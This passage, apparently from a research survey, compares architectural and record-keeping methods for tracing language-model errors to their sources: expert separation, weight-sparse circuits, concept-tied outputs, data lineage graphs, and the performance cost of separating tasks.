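The researchers tested this by keeping only the experts most relevant to a subject. EMO has 14 billion parameters and uses 1 billion for each token. With an eighth of its experts, it lost about 3 points on questions in that subject, while an ordinary model lost about 15. The full EMO model scored 0.8 to 1.9 points below the ordinary one on four of five groups of tests and 0.4 above on the fifth. This test shows whether the relevant experts are enough for a subject. To trace an error, an auditor would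 also need to know whether the ability disappears without them. It might remain, because other experts may have learned some of the same things.

Developers can also add this division to an existing model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes moving hazardous knowledge into designated experts by letting hazardous text update only those experts and the router. The shared parts stay frozen, so they keep whatever they had already learned from hazardous text.

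### Fewer connections

Unlike these methods, the one Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI describe in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) is meant to make each part of a network easier to read. It removes most of the connections. After each training step, the program keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is not zero, so each neuron has only a few input and output connections.

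The researchers used 20 simple tasks in the programming language Python, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with the rest of the network fixed at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the text.

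Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 connections, decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists wrongly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers used the circuit to predict an error nobody had yet seen, which tests an explanation more strictly than tracing a known error back to its source.

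The components are still shared. The four main ones in the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only 9 of them. The circuits also don't show which training data formed them. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a person can explain many of the remaining weights one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models.

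Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of the same ability, both to train and to run. The tested models were small and learned only Python, and the researchers struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They doubt such models will ever be as efficient as ordinary ones. They suggest training a sparse model to imitate an ordinary one layer by layer, then using it to explain the original. In early tests, changing a feature in the sparse copy changed the original's answers in the expected direction.

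### Outputs tied to named concepts

In *Steerling-8B* (2026), the start-up Guide Labs claims that its 8-billion-parameter language model can trace any token it produces to the input, to concepts that people understand and to its training data. According to a forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, the model's final internal state passes through a sparse autoencoder before the output layer, and training seems to push the autoencoder's features to match labelled concepts. In a design like this, each word's score can be split into contributions from the concepts.

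According to the post, training a model to match the labels may only make it look interpretable. Earlier layers could learn to activate the expected concepts while something else determines the answer. Changing a concept and checking whether the output changes partly tests for this. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes tracing a harmful answer to concepts and training documents, then suppressing the concepts. If that stops the answer, the concepts can control it, but this doesn't show that the documents caused it. Testing the documents would require retraining without them, and outsiders can't repeat the training exactly because Guide Labs released the model without its training code.

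The company also disputes that making a model interpretable has to make it less capable. Its technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), states that interpretability and capability both improved as the company increased training compute a thousandfold. Steerling-8B was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens and performs "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data, a phrase that leaves the size of the gap unclear. The company is the only source for all these claims about tracing and performance.

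### Keeping records instead

Developers can make errors easier to trace without changing the network by keeping the training data, a record of how they processed it, and saved copies of the model. A copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a hundred copies fit on one large disk. Copies from which training can be resumed exactly take several times more space, because they must also include the optimiser's state. Storing them still costs far less than training the model again.

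Data lineage, the record of what happened to each item before training, answers a question that the other methods leave open. An influence score may identify a bad example but not how it became bad. Lazzaro, Guglielmi and colleagues (2026), in *PROXAI*, demonstrate a system that connects the two:

1. The user selects a suspicious prediction.
2. Influence functions or TracIn rank the training rows that affected it most. A separate method ranks the columns of the data that matter most to the model.
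3. The system finds those rows or columns in a graph that records every processing step, down to single values.
4. The user follows the graph back to the step that produced them, reads its code, and checks whether a correction works.

A record like this might have shortened the search for the fault in Claude Opus 4.6, where the training data paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. The graph would have shown a translation step for the prompts but not for the responses. However, *PROXAI* is a demonstration, and it starts from an influence ranking, which is uncertain in large networks. If the ranking picks the wrong rows, the graph will accurately trace the history of data that is irrelevant to the error.

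Records don't separate the tasks' contributions to a shared parameter either. To measure one task's contribution, a developer would still have to restart training from a saved copy of the network and leave that task out.

### Whether separation gives up the benefits of sharing

The main objection to separating tasks is that sharing parameters lets them learn from each other's data. Suppose tasks A and B have the same correct answer, and A has 4 noisy examples while B has 96. Averaging A's examples alone leaves an error about half as large as that of a single example, while averaging all 100 reduces it to about a tenth. A design that keeps B's data away from A therefore makes A's typical error five times larger. The drops in performance measured so far are mostly much smaller than this.

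| Design | Largest model tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Masked gradients (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million parameters | 5–6% more computing |
| Core with modules (Roland and colleagues) | 5 billion | General ability slightly lower; up to 10% more active parameters in the layers with modules |
| Routed rewards (Ward and colleagues) | 8 billion, or 32 billion without reinforcement learning | Often worse at the task than with a penalty |
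| Separate experts (Shi and colleagues) | 37 billion | 3.7 points below joint training on the same data with twice the computing, in a smaller version |
| Document pools (Wang and colleagues) | 14 billion | Up to 1.9 points |
| Sparse weights (Gao and colleagues) | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100–1,000 times the computing |

Roland and colleagues reply that their modules learn in the same run as the rest of the network, so the domains can still help one another, and they think this improved performance on the domains they kept. The structure of these networks supports that, because a virology module works with everything the core has computed and so benefits from general text. The design does restrict what the core learns from virology text, but the core loses little if virology is a tiny part of the data.

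That reply is weaker when a developer wants to trace everything. In GRAM's realistic tests, the special domains had only 1 percent as much text as the core data. When a fifth of the children's stories went to modules, the score on general stories was around 0.88, compared with 0.94 in the test with four topics. The settings differed in other ways, but a general model split into many equal parts would probably lose more than these figures suggest. Roland and colleagues also acknowledge that some abilities overlap too much for any design to separate them cleanly.

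Developers also have to choose what each module will cover before training, when they don't yet know which faults will appear. They do know which datasets and rewards they use, so they could give each new reward its own module. OpenAI would not have reserved a module for goblins, but it knew it was adding a reward for the Nerdy personality. A module for that reward could have shown whether goblins in ordinary answers depended on it. The reinforcement-learning experiments suggest that this could work, but they used models of at most 8 billion parameters and isolated only one kind of behaviour at a time.
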